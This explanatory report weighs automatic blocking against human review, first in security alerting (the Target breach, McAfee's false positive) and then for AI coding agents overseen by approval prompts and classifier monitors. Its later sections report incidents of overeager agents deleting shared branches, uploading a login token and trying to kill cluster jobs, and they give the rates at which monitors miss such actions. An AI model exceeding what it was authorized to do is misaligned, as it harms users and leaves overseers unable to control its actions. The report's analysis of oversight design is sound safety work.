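In November and December 2013, thieves stole the details of about 40 million payment cards from Target, a large US retailer, along with the names, addresses, phone numbers or email addresses of up to 70 million customers. *A "Kill Chain" Analysis of the 2013 Target Data Breach* (2014), a report by the Senate Commerce Committee's majority staff, reconstructs the attack from press reports and expert analyses. The thieves got into the network with a password stolen from a refrigeration contractor. They put one program on the cash registers to copy card details and another on a server to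 send the details out.

| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| November 12 | Thieves enter the network |
| November 15–28 | They try out the card-copying program on a few registers |
| About November 28 | Symantec antivirus software detects malicious behavior on a server |
| November 30 | Most registers now have the program; thieves install the data-sending program, and a FireEye detection system raises its first alerts |
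| December 2–3 | Thieves update the data-sending program, FireEye raises more alerts, and card data starts to leave |
| December 12 | The US Justice Department warns Target |
| December 15 | Target removes the program from nearly all its registers |
| December 19 | Target tells the public |

FireEye's product could delete malicious software automatically, but Target's security team had reportedly turned that function off. This claim comes from a March 2014 Bloomberg Businessweek investigation, which according to the Star Tribune quoted mostly unnamed sources. A Reuters story about the investigation, published in The Philadelphia Inquirer as *Target knew of data breach Nov. 30, but declined to act*, attributes the claim to two people who had audited FireEye's role after the breach. FireEye declined to comment. The Senate report cites Businessweek for the claim, so it adds no independent evidence.

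The evidence for what the staff did is better, because Target confirmed part of it. A spokeswoman said that the security team had looked at a small amount of the intruders' activity and decided that it "did not warrant immediate follow up." Somebody therefore reviewed the warnings and made the wrong decision, rather than simply overlooking them as some later accounts suggest.

The alerts gave the reviewers little information about the threat. Businessweek reported that FireEye's software had labeled it "malware.binary," a generic name. Two security consultants who had used FireEye's products told Reuters that analysts rarely get excited about such alerts, and that Target probably received hundreds a day. They also said the vast majority of FireEye's customers turned automatic deletion off, because it was known for mistaking harmless data for malware and could halt email and web traffic. If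 they were right, Target's setting was normal for the industry.

### Would automatic deletion have stopped the theft?

Deleting the program on the server would at least have interrupted the thieves, and according to the Senate report it could have blocked the theft. But the other program would have kept copying cards at the registers, and the thieves would still have had access to the network and could have tried another way to send out the data.

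The first FireEye alerts came about two days before any card data left Target, so even an analyst who took a whole day to investigate would have been in time. Automatic deletion would have helped because it didn't depend on anyone recognizing the danger. At level 6 on Sheridan and Verplank's scale, the software could have waited several hours for a veto before deleting a file, which would have given analysts time to rescue legitimate ones.

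NAFCU, a trade group for credit unions, describes a document alleging that Target delayed its response to avoid interrupting sales on Cyber Monday, December 2, the day the card data began to leave its network. The allegation is unproven, and credit unions had lost money in the breach. Still, a needless interruption would have cost Target much more that day than on an ordinary Monday.

### Who paid

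By the end of 2016, the breach had cost Target $292 million, of which insurers paid $90 million, according to the law firm Mintz (2017). Mintz adds a settlement with state governments to the remaining $202 million, but Fortune (2017) reports that Target had already counted the settlement in its reserves.

At a hearing recorded in the Senate Commerce Committee's *Protecting Personal Consumer Information from Cyber Attacks and Data Breaches* (2015), Senator Claire McCaskill said banks and credit unions also bore costs of about $200 million, citing the cards they had to replace. Card networks can pass some of that cost back to a retailer that broke their security rules, so the two totals may overlap. McCaskill argued that a company has less incentive to protect data if others bear the losses.

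That incentive also affects whether an organization lets a tool act on its own. Target would have borne nearly all the harm if its security tool had deleted a file it needed, but only part of the harm if the tool had missed a theft. Michigan's unemployment office had the opposite incentive and let its computer act too freely.

A rough calculation shows how much disruption automatic deletion could have caused and still been worthwhile. Suppose Target's software raised 300 alerts a day, or about 110,000 a year, and one alert a year came from an attack that would cost $292 million. If deletion prevented the whole loss, deleting every flagged file would be better than ignoring every alert as long as a needless deletion cost less than about $2,700 on average. If such an attack came only once in ten years, the limit would be about $270. Losing one email attachment usually costs less than that,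 but losing a file that the checkout system needs could cost far more. Whether automatic deletion is worthwhile therefore depends on where in the company the software is allowed to delete files.

Blame was hard to assign within Target. John Mulligan, the chief financial officer, said at the hearing that several teams handled data security and reported to different executives. The committee's chairman, Jay Rockefeller, replied that the chief executive and the board ultimately had to accept responsibility.

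### McAfee's false positive

On April 21, 2010, the antivirus company McAfee sent its customers a routine update to its software's list of threats. The update made the software mistake svchost.exe, a core Windows file, for a virus called W32/Wecorl.a. Many legitimate programs use svchost.exe, but malicious software often hides in it too, so a scanner has good reason to examine it (Krebs on Security, 2010).

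When the software quarantined the wrongly flagged file, computers running a common version of Windows XP restarted repeatedly, according to Microsoft (2010). US-CERT's *McAfee DAT 5958 Issues* (2010), a notice from the US government's computer emergency team, links the failure to the software's attempt to clean the file, so a false alert alone would have left the computers running.

McAfee said the update affected 0.5 percent of its corporate customers. eWeek's *McAfee AV Update Issue Should Make Businesses Consider Controlled Approach* reported that police and hospitals were among them. Tom's Hardware's *McAfee Update is Shutting Down Windows XP PCs* gave an early, unsourced estimate that put the number affected in the tens of thousands.

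The machines were also hard to repair. SANS Internet Storm Center's *McAfee DAT 5958 Update Issues* reports that McAfee's company-wide update tool seemed to have spread the faulty list faster. Quarantine is supposed to be reversible, but staff could not use the same tool to reverse the damage because the quarantine had cut the affected computers off from the network.

Suppose 30,000 computers failed and each took half an hour to fix. The repairs would take 15,000 hours, or 1,875 eight-hour working days, not counting the work people couldn't do in the meantime. With the software in alert-only mode, the same mistake would have produced 30,000 alerts. But an analyst who saw the same Windows file flagged as infected on every computer in the building would soon suspect the update, and could dismiss all the alerts together.

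The threshold rule from the start of this report treats each intervention as a separate event with its own cost C. This works for table saws, because a needless stop in one workshop doesn't affect the next. But copies of the same security software make the same errors, so many computers can fail at once, and C per computer rises when they do. A hospital can manage with one broken computer, since staff can use another, but not with hundreds.

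A company can limit the damage by installing each update on a few computers first and waiting to see whether they keep working, though this delays protection against new threats for the rest. Waiting an hour or so might have been enough to catch an error as obvious as McAfee's.

McAfee blamed a change in its quality assurance and offered to pay customers' reasonable repair expenses, as IEEE Spectrum's *McAfee To Pay Reasonable Expenses For Fixing Last Week's False Positive Gaffe* reports. Security companies, like the makers of hospital monitors, have less to fear from a correct alert that the customer dismisses.

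### More alerts than anyone can read

A team that keeps its software in alert-only mode needs enough people to read the alerts. If a company gets 4,500 alerts a day and each takes ten minutes to review, it needs 750 hours of work a day, or about 94 analysts working eight-hour days. The company would need more analysts to cover weekends and holidays.

That number of alerts is not unusual. *99% False Positives* (Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic, 2022) reports a survey of 20 security staff, 45 percent of whom received fewer than 5,000 alerts a day. Some received more than 100,000, in teams of fewer than 20 analysts. Even 20 analysts working eight hours every day on nothing else would have less than six seconds for each alert. Yang, Chen and colleagues (2024) collected 115 million network alerts from one security team over four years, about 79,000 a day. At ten minutes per alert, handling them would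 take more than 1,600 people working eight hours every day.

No team reads all of its alerts. Most use software to combine related alerts and discard others before staff see them. Mulligan testified that Target's systems recorded more than a billion events on an average day, and that its tools reduced them to a few hundred for staff to review. The staff then opened dozens of cases for further investigation. Reviewing 300 alerts a day at ten minutes each would take about six analysts, which a company of Target's size could afford.

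So the number of alerts alone probably doesn't explain Target's mistake. If most alerts with a generic label had turned out to be harmless, analysts would have learned to expect the next one to be harmless, even when they had time to look at it. The nurses in Philadelphia seem to have learned in a similar way which alarms could wait.

Analysts also make mistakes on alerts they examine. In *Can SOC Operators Explain their Decisions while Triaging Alarms*, Moosmann, Pekaric and Apruzzese (2026) showed 12 employees of a security team real alarms from their own workplace. The employees correctly judged whether an alarm was a real security problem 83 percent of the time, but could rarely justify their answer correctly. The overall figure doesn't measure how many real attacks they would dismiss. Their weak explanations are also a problem for a company that keeps people in charge so that somebody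 can account for each decision.

### What analysts mean by a false positive

Alahmadi and colleagues also interviewed 21 people from seven security teams, mostly in the UK. One said that 99 percent of the team's alarms were false positives, "but we still have to look at them." The researchers asked what counted as a false positive and found that analysts used the term for two kinds of alarm.

Some were ordinary false alarms. Others were what one interviewee called benign triggers, in which the software correctly finds what it was looking for, but the organization has a legitimate reason for it. For example, software may report every computer with an outdated and vulnerable version of Java. Many companies knowingly keep old versions, so they get large numbers of accurate alarms they don't intend to act on.

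The researchers concluded that most of the 99 percent were benign triggers. They based this on interviews with experienced staff, whom managers had helped to choose, rather than on a count of alarms. An earlier study by Kokulu and colleagues found that security staff didn't see false positives as a major problem. The two results may conflict less than they seem if some staff don't count benign triggers as false positives.

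One analyst had a customer who apparently sold folding tables, or "drop tables." "Drop table" is also a database command that deletes a table of data, and attackers sometimes type it into websites hoping the database will run it. The software reported an attack every time the customer sold a drop table. The team couldn't turn the rule off because it was also meant to catch real attacks. Each of these alarms takes a moment of an analyst's attention in alert-only mode, but blocking mode might have stopped the customer from selling tables.

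The Java alarms are already accurate, so a more accurate detector wouldn't help. The software would need a list of the old programs the company relies on, and analysts often lack such information themselves. One team investigated a surge of unusual network traffic and eventually learned that colleagues had installed a new security tool without telling them. The networking staff, who sat next to them, hadn't known either. Software allowed to block the traffic might have cut off the new security tool.

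### Which actions to automate

Eighteen of the 20 people in the survey agreed that a human should take part in detecting possible attacks and in the initial analysis. Alahmadi and colleagues write that most security teams avoid automated decisions that could disrupt the business, because false positives have made them distrust their tools. They state this as background and did not measure it.

The interviews point to other reasons as well. Some teams work for outside customers and lack the authority to act. An analyst at one such firm said that it could notify customers but not shut down communications on their networks. Fear of blame also made teams reluctant to interrupt a service. Another interviewee said that security teams had to keep systems available "above all else," because an outage could lead to fines. Analysts at firms with outside customers also feared looking incompetent if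 they missed something, so they passed many doubtful alarms on to customers.

Teams don't have to choose a single setting for everything. The possible actions differ a good deal in what a mistake would do:

| Automatic action | Effect of a mistake | How staff undo it |
|---|---|---|
| Block an outside address | Nobody in the company can reach services at that address | Remove the block |
| Isolate a laptop from the network | One person can't work online | Reconnect it, if the security team can still reach it |
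| Disable an account | A person, or a program that uses the account, loses access everywhere | Enable it again |
| Quarantine a file | Programs that need the file fail | Restore it, if the computer still starts |
| Delete a file | Programs that need the file fail | Find a clean copy |

Isolating a laptop is a good action to automate because a mistake affects one person and is easy to reverse. It also stops an intruder from using that laptop to reach the rest of the network. Isolating the server that processes a retailer's payments could stop sales in every store, so a company might reasonably let software isolate the laptop but require a person's approval for the server. Accounts need similar care, since an ordinary employee's account may matter much less than the one that runs the company's backups.

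Blocking an internet address usually does little harm, but it may not help much. One interviewed analyst found alarms based on these addresses unreliable because attackers change them. A block prevents harm only until the attacker switches to another address.

After the breach, Target sped up the introduction of whitelisting on its registers. Whitelisting software lets only approved programs run and blocks the rest without waiting for a person to decide. It should rarely be wrong on a register, which needs only a few programs that the company can approve in advance. Office workers may have good reasons to install new programs, so an unfamiliar program is much more likely to be malicious on a register than on an office laptop.

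The Senate report suggests a similar rule for outgoing data, under which Target's network could send files only to outside servers on an approved list. The thieves reportedly used servers in Russia, Miami and Brazil. A short list would have excluded all three, while a rule against sending data to Russia would have missed the one in Miami.

### When attackers work faster

Target's analysts had about two days between the first FireEye alert and the start of the theft. Attackers who use AI agents to navigate a network and copy data could leave much less time. If the theft starts ten minutes after the alert, a review that begins an hour after the alert can't prevent it. Companies that run AI coding agents have a related problem, because those agents can also act faster than people can review their actions.

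Faster attacks raise d, the harm from delay in the formula for what is lost by asking a person. They don't make the alerts more precise or a needless shutdown less damaging. They therefore strengthen the case for automating mild actions much more than the case for letting software shut down a payment system. For example, software could hold a large outgoing transfer until an analyst has looked at it, which would restore some of the time lost to the attacker's speed.

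Automatic responses also give attackers something new to exploit. Unlike the ground that a fighter jet's collision system detects, an intruder can set off a security monitor on purpose. If ten wrong passwords disable an account, an attacker who knows the employees' usernames can lock out the whole staff, including the security team. A company that automates this response needs at least one well-protected emergency account that the software can't disable.

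## AI agents, approval prompts and monitors that block

An AI coding agent is a program that writes and changes software on request. Someone supervising one has far less time than Target's analysts had, and may have to judge a risky action in seconds, dozens of times a day. Early versions of these agents asked the user to approve each command. In 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI, which make two widely used agents, began letting a second AI model approve or block commands instead.

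### How a coding agent works

*Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent as a loop of planning how to make progress, acting and observing the result. A language model does the planning. The software around it, called the harness, turns the model's text into actions and feeds back the results. An agent asked to fix a bug might search the project's files, edit one, run the tests, read the error message and edit the file again. The harness can also pause the loop until a person approves the next action.

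A developer can see, inspect and undo an agent's edits, but a command can delete data, and reading a file can expose a password, without leaving any trace in the finished code. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, therefore treat reviewing an agent's code and approving its actions as two separate checks.

Anthropic's agent, Claude Code, originally asked the user before running commands or modifying files. *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, which Anthropic published in March 2026, lists incidents at the company that show why this caution was reasonable. In one, an agent misread an instruction and deleted branches (separate lines of work) from a shared code store. Another agent uploaded an engineer's login token to an internal computing cluster, and a third tried to change the structure of a live database. Anthropic attributes all three to overeagerness,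 meaning the agent was working on the user's task but went further than the user intended.

An approval prompt, level 5 on Sheridan and Verplank's scale, protects the user only if the user reads it.

### Almost every prompt gets a yes

Users accepted 93 percent of Claude Code's approval prompts, according to the March account. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), published in August, puts the figure at 97 percent. A high approval rate doesn't prove that users are careless, because if one command in 1,000 were dangerous, a perfect reviewer would still approve 99.9 percent of them.

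When Claude Code presented a plan for a whole task, however, users rejected it 39 percent of the time. Plans may be wrong more often than commands, but developers are also likely to have opinions on the questions a plan raises.

Experienced users of Claude Code approve fewer actions one at a time. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports, from an Anthropic study, that new users give the agent full automatic approval in about 20 percent of sessions and that this share rises with experience. Experienced users also interrupt the agent more often, in about 9 percent of turns compared with 5 percent for new users, according to The Greek Courier's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), which reproduces the study's text. Anthropic interprets this as a change of strategy, from approving each step in advance to letting the agent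 work and stepping in when something goes wrong. That can be sensible for edits, which are easy to undo, but interrupting the agent doesn't help once a command has deleted a database.

Many users also switch the prompts off. Anthropic reports that by June 2026, 49.5 percent of people using Claude Code from the command line had written a rule approving certain commands in advance. Many of these rules covered any program written in a language such as Python, which in practice allows nearly anything. A quarter of interactive sessions began with all permission checks bypassed. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) reports that OpenAI found similar rules among its own staff. Fighter pilots had similarly switched off ground warnings that sounded too often.

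### What reviewers miss

Anthropic hired 1,053 paid testers for a coding study and, partway through each session, replaced one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not what for. Only 143 (13.6 percent) refused the command. Anthropic's classifier, a program that sorts actions into safe and dangerous, blocked 937 (89 percent) of the same commands.

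The testers caught about 17 percent of dangerous commands early in a session and only about 5 percent after 50 or more prompts. They were working in an artificial environment with nothing of their own to lose, so developers protecting their own projects might do better. Anthropic also had a product to promote. Low stakes can't easily explain the fall, though, because the stakes were low throughout.

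The testers refused only 6 of the 116 commands that the classifier allowed, or 5 percent, compared with 137 of the 937 it blocked, or 15 percent. People apparently found the same commands hard to judge as the classifier did, so an inattentive person reviewing what the classifier allowed would have caught even less than the testers' overall record suggests.

The experiment counted only the dangerous commands that the testers and the classifier missed. It doesn't show how often the testers refused harmless commands, so it compares the two on sensitivity but not on precision.

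Wu and colleagues surveyed 203 developers in August and September 2026. They had received 583 submissions but excluded most of them, largely because people had answered suspiciously fast. Of the 203, 64 percent said they often approved at least one type of action without close review. The most common type was access to the internet or outside tools, at 36 percent, and the least common was reading passwords or other sensitive files, at 21 percent.

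Developers who carefully reviewed most or all of an agent's code were hardly more careful about approving its actions. Of these developers, 61 percent often approved at least one type of action without close review, compared with 67 percent of the others, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Knowing about the risks didn't seem to help either. Among developers who had heard of a security or privacy problem involving agents, 70 percent often approved actions without close review, compared with 43 percent of those who hadn't. This gap remained after the researchers adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents, since heavy users may both hear about more incidents and approve more actions.

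Developers who inspected diffs (line-by-line displays of what has changed) were less likely to approve four of the riskier types of action without looking. Wu and colleagues suggest that a diff gives people something concrete to check. A permission prompt often shows only a command, so the user has to work out what it would do.

### Thirty-six people and an agent with hidden faults

Reviewing the finished code is supposed to catch what approval prompts miss. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) tested how well people do this. Thirty-six participants, most with intermediate skill in Python, each completed six short programming tasks with a coding agent whose mistakes the researchers had planned. The agent's code was correct for two tasks. For two others, it failed the automatic checks, and a comment explained why. For the remaining two, the code had a silent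 defect, meaning that it passed the checks but broke one of the written requirements. The researchers warned participants in the instructions that the checks covered only basic functions.

In one task, the agent had to calculate a customer's balance, but its code ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Anyone who tested a charge followed by an equal refund would have seen that the balance wasn't zero.

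Participants fixed the silent defect in 28 of 71 tasks, or 39 percent. In 34 of the other 43 tasks, they rated their confidence in the solution at 4 or 5 out of 5.

In 65 of the 71 tasks, participants did something beyond running the required checks, but in 23 they did only general checks, such as rerunning the supplied example or asking the agent to check its own work. They produced evidence of the defect in 35 tasks but didn't recognize it in five of those. People who fixed the defect spent an average of 10.8 minutes on the task, compared with 5.8 for those who didn't.

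Beginner programmers fixed 17 percent of the silent defects, intermediate ones 39 percent and advanced ones 57 percent. Experience with AI agents made no measurable difference.

A visible failure seemed to make people more alert, but only briefly. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came immediately after a task with a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. The second result comes from only six people, so this is weak evidence. Participants also fixed 51 percent of silent defects in the second half of the study, after they had learned which of their first three solutions were wrong, compared with 28 percent in the first half.

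Four of the six tasks contained a fault. A developer whose agent is nearly always right has much less reason to be suspicious, and would probably catch fewer silent defects than these participants did. However, one participant said that the tasks felt unimportant and that serious work would get more checking, which is a reason to expect developers to catch more.

### How experienced developers supervise agents

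Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu interviewed 17 developers in July and August 2025 for *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026). Most of the developers had at least seven years of programming experience, and 12 worked at Microsoft, where the researchers also worked.

The developers described four kinds of oversight. They set limits before the agent started, such as a list of things it must never delete. They planned the work with it, often splitting a large task into small ones. A few watched it work. They reviewed the result afterward, and talked about this step most.

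They rarely watched in real time, and most never looked at the agent's reasoning unprompted. Dhanorkar and colleagues think this was because the tasks were small and finished quickly. Agents have since taken on much longer tasks, where a glance at the end is a poorer substitute for watching.

The developers took four shortcuts when reviewing. They:

- treated the agent's plan as a reliable account of what it had done;
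- took passing tests as proof that the code was correct;
- skimmed the output for anything that looked odd;
- trusted the agent when they didn't know the subject themselves.

The second shortcut did not work for Dissanayake and colleagues' participants, whose silent defects all passed the tests. The fourth removes the check where the person is least likely to notice a mistake. One developer had released a feature in Go, a language they hadn't known a month earlier, after reading every line and deciding that the code "looked legit."

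Interviewees didn't always take shortcuts. One developer read and approved every line of serious software, because colleagues relied on knowing exactly how it worked, while another let the agent "run wild" on prototypes. Dhanorkar and colleagues regard the shortcuts as necessary adaptations to more output than anyone can read. The interview sample was small and came mostly from one company, so it can't be used to estimate how common the shortcuts are.

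### A classifier in place of the prompt

Anthropic's auto mode replaces most of Claude Code's prompts with a blocking monitor, which checks an action before it runs and can stop it. Anthropic describes three tiers:

1. **Safe tools.** The agent can read and search files without a check, as these actions change nothing. Narrow rules that the user has written, such as permission to run a code formatter, also still apply.
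2. **Edits inside the project.** These also go ahead, because the user can review and reverse them later.
3. **Everything else.** Shell commands, web requests and changes outside the project go to the classifier.

The classifier is itself a language model that reads the user's messages and the agent's actions and judges whether the user authorized what the agent is about to do. "Clean up my branches," for example, doesn't authorize deleting a batch of them. Its input excludes the agent's explanations so that they can't influence the decision.

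It works in two stages. A fast filter, with instructions to block when in doubt, examines every action that reaches the third tier. If it flags one, the model looks again and reasons through the case before deciding. Anthropic published error rates for both:

| | Harmless actions blocked (10,000 real actions) | Overeager actions missed (52 real cases) | Data leaks missed (1,000 invented cases) |
|---|---|---|---|
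| Fast filter alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The 17 percent figure, which Anthropic calls "the honest number," is uncertain because it is based on only 52 cases. The true rate could be anywhere from about 9 to 30 percent. The cases came from sessions in which an employee had refused the action or someone had flagged it afterward, so they leave out any overeager action that nobody noticed.

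When the classifier blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and an instruction to find a safer way, and the user isn't interrupted. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user. In a mode with no user to ask, it shuts down instead.

Users can also reserve some decisions for themselves. According to Anthropic's *Configure auto mode*, rules that forbid an action or require a prompt apply before the classifier checks the action. A company could let the classifier decide on actions in test systems and require a person's approval for anything that involves the customer database.

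### Whether the blocks are worth it

Anthropic doesn't say how common dangerous actions are. If one in 1,000 were dangerous, then out of 10,000 actions the classifier would block about 8 of the 10 dangerous ones and 40 harmless ones, for a precision of about 17 percent. By the threshold rule, blocking would be worthwhile if a dangerous action did more than about five times as much harm as a false block. That condition is easy to meet, because a false block usually leads to one retry, while a dangerous command can destroy months of work.

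The second stage gives up some protection to reduce false blocks. With the same numbers, the fast filter alone would catch one more of the 10 dangerous actions but make about 810 more false blocks. That would be worthwhile if the dangerous action did more than about 800 times the harm of a false block, which deleting a live database surely would. But an agent falsely blocked on every twelfth action would be nearly useless for long tasks, and many users would go back to bypassing every check. Auto-GCAS's designers faced the same problem and also gave up some protection to keep pilots from switching the system off.

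In auto mode, the classifier can let actions through without asking anyone, as well as block them. If a monitor that only adds blocks misses a harmful action, the user is no worse off than without the monitor, but when auto mode's classifier misses one, nobody reviews it. Whether auto mode makes people safer therefore depends on how well they were reviewing actions before. Anthropic said in March that it was a substantial improvement for people who had been skipping all the prompts, but arguably a step backward for anyone who approved each action carefully.

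By August, the company had concluded that few people were that careful, and it made auto mode the default for new sessions on most of its individual and team plans. Apart from the experiment with paid testers, its main evidence came from real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. A serious harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested appeared in 6.3 percent of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4 percent of those in auto mode. A model graded the harm, and users had chosen their own mode, so the two groups may have differed in other ways. The safety systems may also have flagged sessions in one mode more often than in the other.

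Anthropic also reports three actions that the classifier stopped inside the company. In one, an agent had tried to shut down processes across about 2,000 units of a computing cluster and queued deletions that would have ended training jobs on hundreds of processors. Preventing one incident of that size could justify a great many retries.

A figure from one customer, the payroll company Gusto, is less persuasive. About 10 percent of its sessions included a block, which Anthropic presents as evidence that the classifier is useful. But with a false positive rate of 0.4 percent and 26 checked actions per session, about 10 percent of sessions would include a false block even if the agent never did anything dangerous.

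The software developer Simon Willison accepts that auto mode is better than constant requests for approval, but points out that it missed 11 percent of the dangerous commands in Anthropic's experiment. Anthropic advises people to review the agent's actions themselves when the agent makes high-stakes changes to live systems.

### OpenAI's version

OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, normally works inside a sandbox, a restricted area where it can edit certain files and run commands but can't reach the internet. It needs approval to do anything outside it. With *Auto-review*, a separate AI agent handles most of these requests. As of May 2026, Codex still sent these requests to the user by default, according to its settings guide.

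| | Claude Code auto mode | Codex Auto-review |
|---|---|---|
| Needs no check | Reading files, editing the project, narrow rules set by the user | Anything the sandbox already allows |
| The reviewer reads | User's messages and agent's actions | Also the agent's updates and the results of its actions |
| After a block | Agent gets the reason and looks for a safer way | Same, or the agent stops and asks the user |
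| Repeated blocks | Returns to manual approval after 3 in a row or 20 in a session | Stops the agent's turn after 3 in a row or 10 in the last 50 reviews |

The user can overrule Codex's reviewer by approving a blocked action for one retry. The reviewer receives the approval but can still block the retry if the organization's policy doesn't let users make that exception.

Trębacz and colleagues give an illustration from OpenAI's own use of Codex. Out of 10,000 actions, 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox and 720 needed approval. The reviewer approved 713 and denied seven. In four of the seven cases Codex found a safer way, and in the other three it stopped and asked the user. A person would therefore have faced three questions instead of 720, and could have given each one careful attention.

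OpenAI's Auto-review correctly denied 90.3 percent of overeager actions in a test that used invented cases. The figure for Anthropic's auto mode was 83 percent, but its test used real cases, so the two results don't show which product is safer. OpenAI warns that Auto-review can make mistakes and does not guarantee security.

Sandboxing handled 93 percent of the actions in this example before anyone had to judge them. OpenAI advises users who get too many reviews to adjust the sandbox to cover more of their safe, routine work, instead of teaching the reviewer to approve more.

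### Should a person keep the decision?

Eric Brandwine, a vice president at Amazon Security, argues that people who are repeatedly asked to approve actions start approving them out of habit. They start well, he says, but "pretty quickly they'll be doing a poor job." The technology news site The Next Web reports that he compares this to an emergency room, where a new nurse responds to every alarm but becomes less disciplined after weeks of false ones, and eventually a real emergency goes unanswered.

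The fall from 17 to 5 percent among Anthropic's testers supports Brandwine's point about prompts. The comparison with nurses is weaker. Staff in the Philadelphia and Swedish hospitals still responded quickly to the most urgent alarms, which they could tell from minor ones by the sound, the display or what they knew of the patient. Permission prompts tend to look alike whether the command lists some files or deletes them, which makes it much harder to ignore only the harmless ones.

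Brandwine would replace approval with what he calls "accountability end to end." Each agent at Amazon has its own identity, and logs record on whose behalf it acted. If an agent causes an outage, the person who deployed it is responsible. Fixed rules forbid destructive actions, and each agent has a limit on what it may do.

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, agree that people stop reading the prompts but draw a different conclusion. They argue that human oversight remains essential because nobody can test in advance everything an agent might do, and that oversight fails because companies design agents without considering what an overseer needs. They want developers to add deliberate pauses at important moments and displays that help people regain their understanding of what the agent is doing. They also want employers to train staff to recognize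 fatigue, rotate them, and give them work that maintains their skills.

Their position paper gives reasons to expect these measures to work but doesn't test them. Anthropic's comparison doesn't show whether they work either, because its testers clicked through ordinary prompts without any of this help. The two sides disagree mostly about whether reviewers with better support could keep up, and what resources that would take.

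People who want to keep a human decision have three main worries about handing it to a monitor.

**False blocks** of commands can delay urgent work, such as repairing a website that is down. They are the least serious of the three for coding agents, because a block usually leads to a retry and the user can change modes. They would matter more for an agent running a process that is dangerous to stop.

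**Responsibility.** Brandwine's rule makes it clear who is responsible, but it isn't obviously fair. The person who deployed an agent may never have seen the action that caused the damage, or had any say in how the monitor worked. Keeping an approval button doesn't solve this, since someone who clicks yes hundreds of times a day can end up in what Elish calls a moral crumple zone. According to The Next Web, IBM warned that putting humans in the loop can amount to "liability laundering," and called instead for human accountability at every stage of development.

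**Shared errors.** Backslash Security thinks auto mode is almost certainly better than the people it replaces, but asks whether one AI model should guard another. Anthropic's classifier was a Claude model checking a Claude agent. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had consented to it. Overeager agents make much the same mistake when they go beyond what the user allowed. If both models misread the same instructions, the monitor will be least reliable when the agent is exceeding its permission.

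People aren't fully independent reviewers either, judging by how rarely Anthropic's testers caught what the classifier missed. A model from another company might make different mistakes, though the published results don't include such a test. A fixed rule, such as one against deleting the customer database, doesn't depend on anyone's interpretation of what the user intended.

Independent checks also need the power to change what happens. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, examined 95 failed runs by teams of AI agents. In 72 percent, the record contained evidence against the error before the run failed, and in 88 percent of those no agent acted on it. Something flagged a problem in 31 percent of the runs, but no response removed the error. The sample makes flags look less useful than they are, because it includes only failed runs and a run that an agent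 had corrected would usually not have failed. Another limitation is that a Claude model labeled the runs. Still, Wang and colleagues found that independent judges reading the unused evidence could have caught most of the errors.

Companies are also giving AI more of the decisions that come after the approval prompt. *Introducing Claude Ship* (Anthropic, November 2026) announced that Claude can review pull requests, which are proposed changes to shared code, and approve those that a team's policy allows. A team could now use Claude to write a change, check the commands involved and approve the result, leaving people to make decisions mainly by setting the policy.

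### What European law requires

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk AI systems, such as those that help decide who gets a job or a loan. Developers must design these systems so that overseers can understand the systems' limits, notice when something is wrong, and interpret the output correctly. Overseers must also be able to keep automation bias in mind, disregard or reverse the output, and stop the system.

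Article 14 of the EU AI Act, which requires human oversight of high-risk AI systems, doesn't generally require a person to approve each action. One exception is remote biometric identification, such as matching a face in a crowd, where two people must normally confirm a match before anyone acts on it. A monitor that blocks dangerous actions is compatible with the article as long as people can still understand, override and stop the system. A coding agent used for ordinary software would usually not count as high-risk, so the article would not apply to it.

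An approval button alone might not be enough, since the law requires effective oversight. Mitchell and colleagues object that such rules barely address whether overseers can realistically meet these requirements at each decision.

The Act originally applied these duties to most high-risk systems from August 2, 2026. In May 2026, negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states provisionally agreed to postpone them to December 2, 2027, or to August 2, 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices. On that timetable, Article 14 does not yet apply in late 2026.

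## How to spend a fixed number of human reviews

An organization that keeps people in charge of an AI system, by choice or because the law requires it, still has to decide which actions those people review. Suppose a system takes 10,000 actions a day, 10 of them harmful, and a team has a review budget of 50, the number it can properly review in a day. Suppose also that a reviewer who examines a harmful action recognizes and stops it 90 percent of the time.

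Ninety percent is a generous estimate of the share of harmful actions that reviewers stop. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026), one group of participants approved 96 of the 238 overreaching actions that permission prompts showed them, stopping about 60 percent. The paid testers in Anthropic's experiment refused fewer than 14 percent of dangerous commands. A lower rate would shrink most of the results below in proportion without changing which option is best, but it matters a great deal for automatic blocking.

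Fifty actions picked at random each day would include a harmful one only about once every 20 days, so the team needs a monitor to choose which actions to review.

### Why the monitor with more misses can protect better

The monitor in this report's first worked example (sensitivity 95 percent, false positive rate 1 percent) raises about 109 alerts a day, more than twice what the team can review. A stricter setting, with a sensitivity of 70 percent and a false positive rate of 0.3 percent, raises 37. If the team picks 50 of the loose monitor's alerts at random, or reviews all of the strict monitor's, an average day looks like this:

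| | Loose | Strict |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful actions flagged | 9.5 | 7 |
| Harmless actions flagged | 99.9 | 30 |
| Precision | 9% | 19% |
| Share of alerts reviewed | 46% | 100% |
| Harmful actions examined | 4.3 | 7 |
| Harmful actions caught | 3.9 | 6.3 |

The strict monitor misses three harmful actions a day, and the loose one misses one every two days. But nobody reads the alerts for more than half of the harmful actions that the loose monitor flags.

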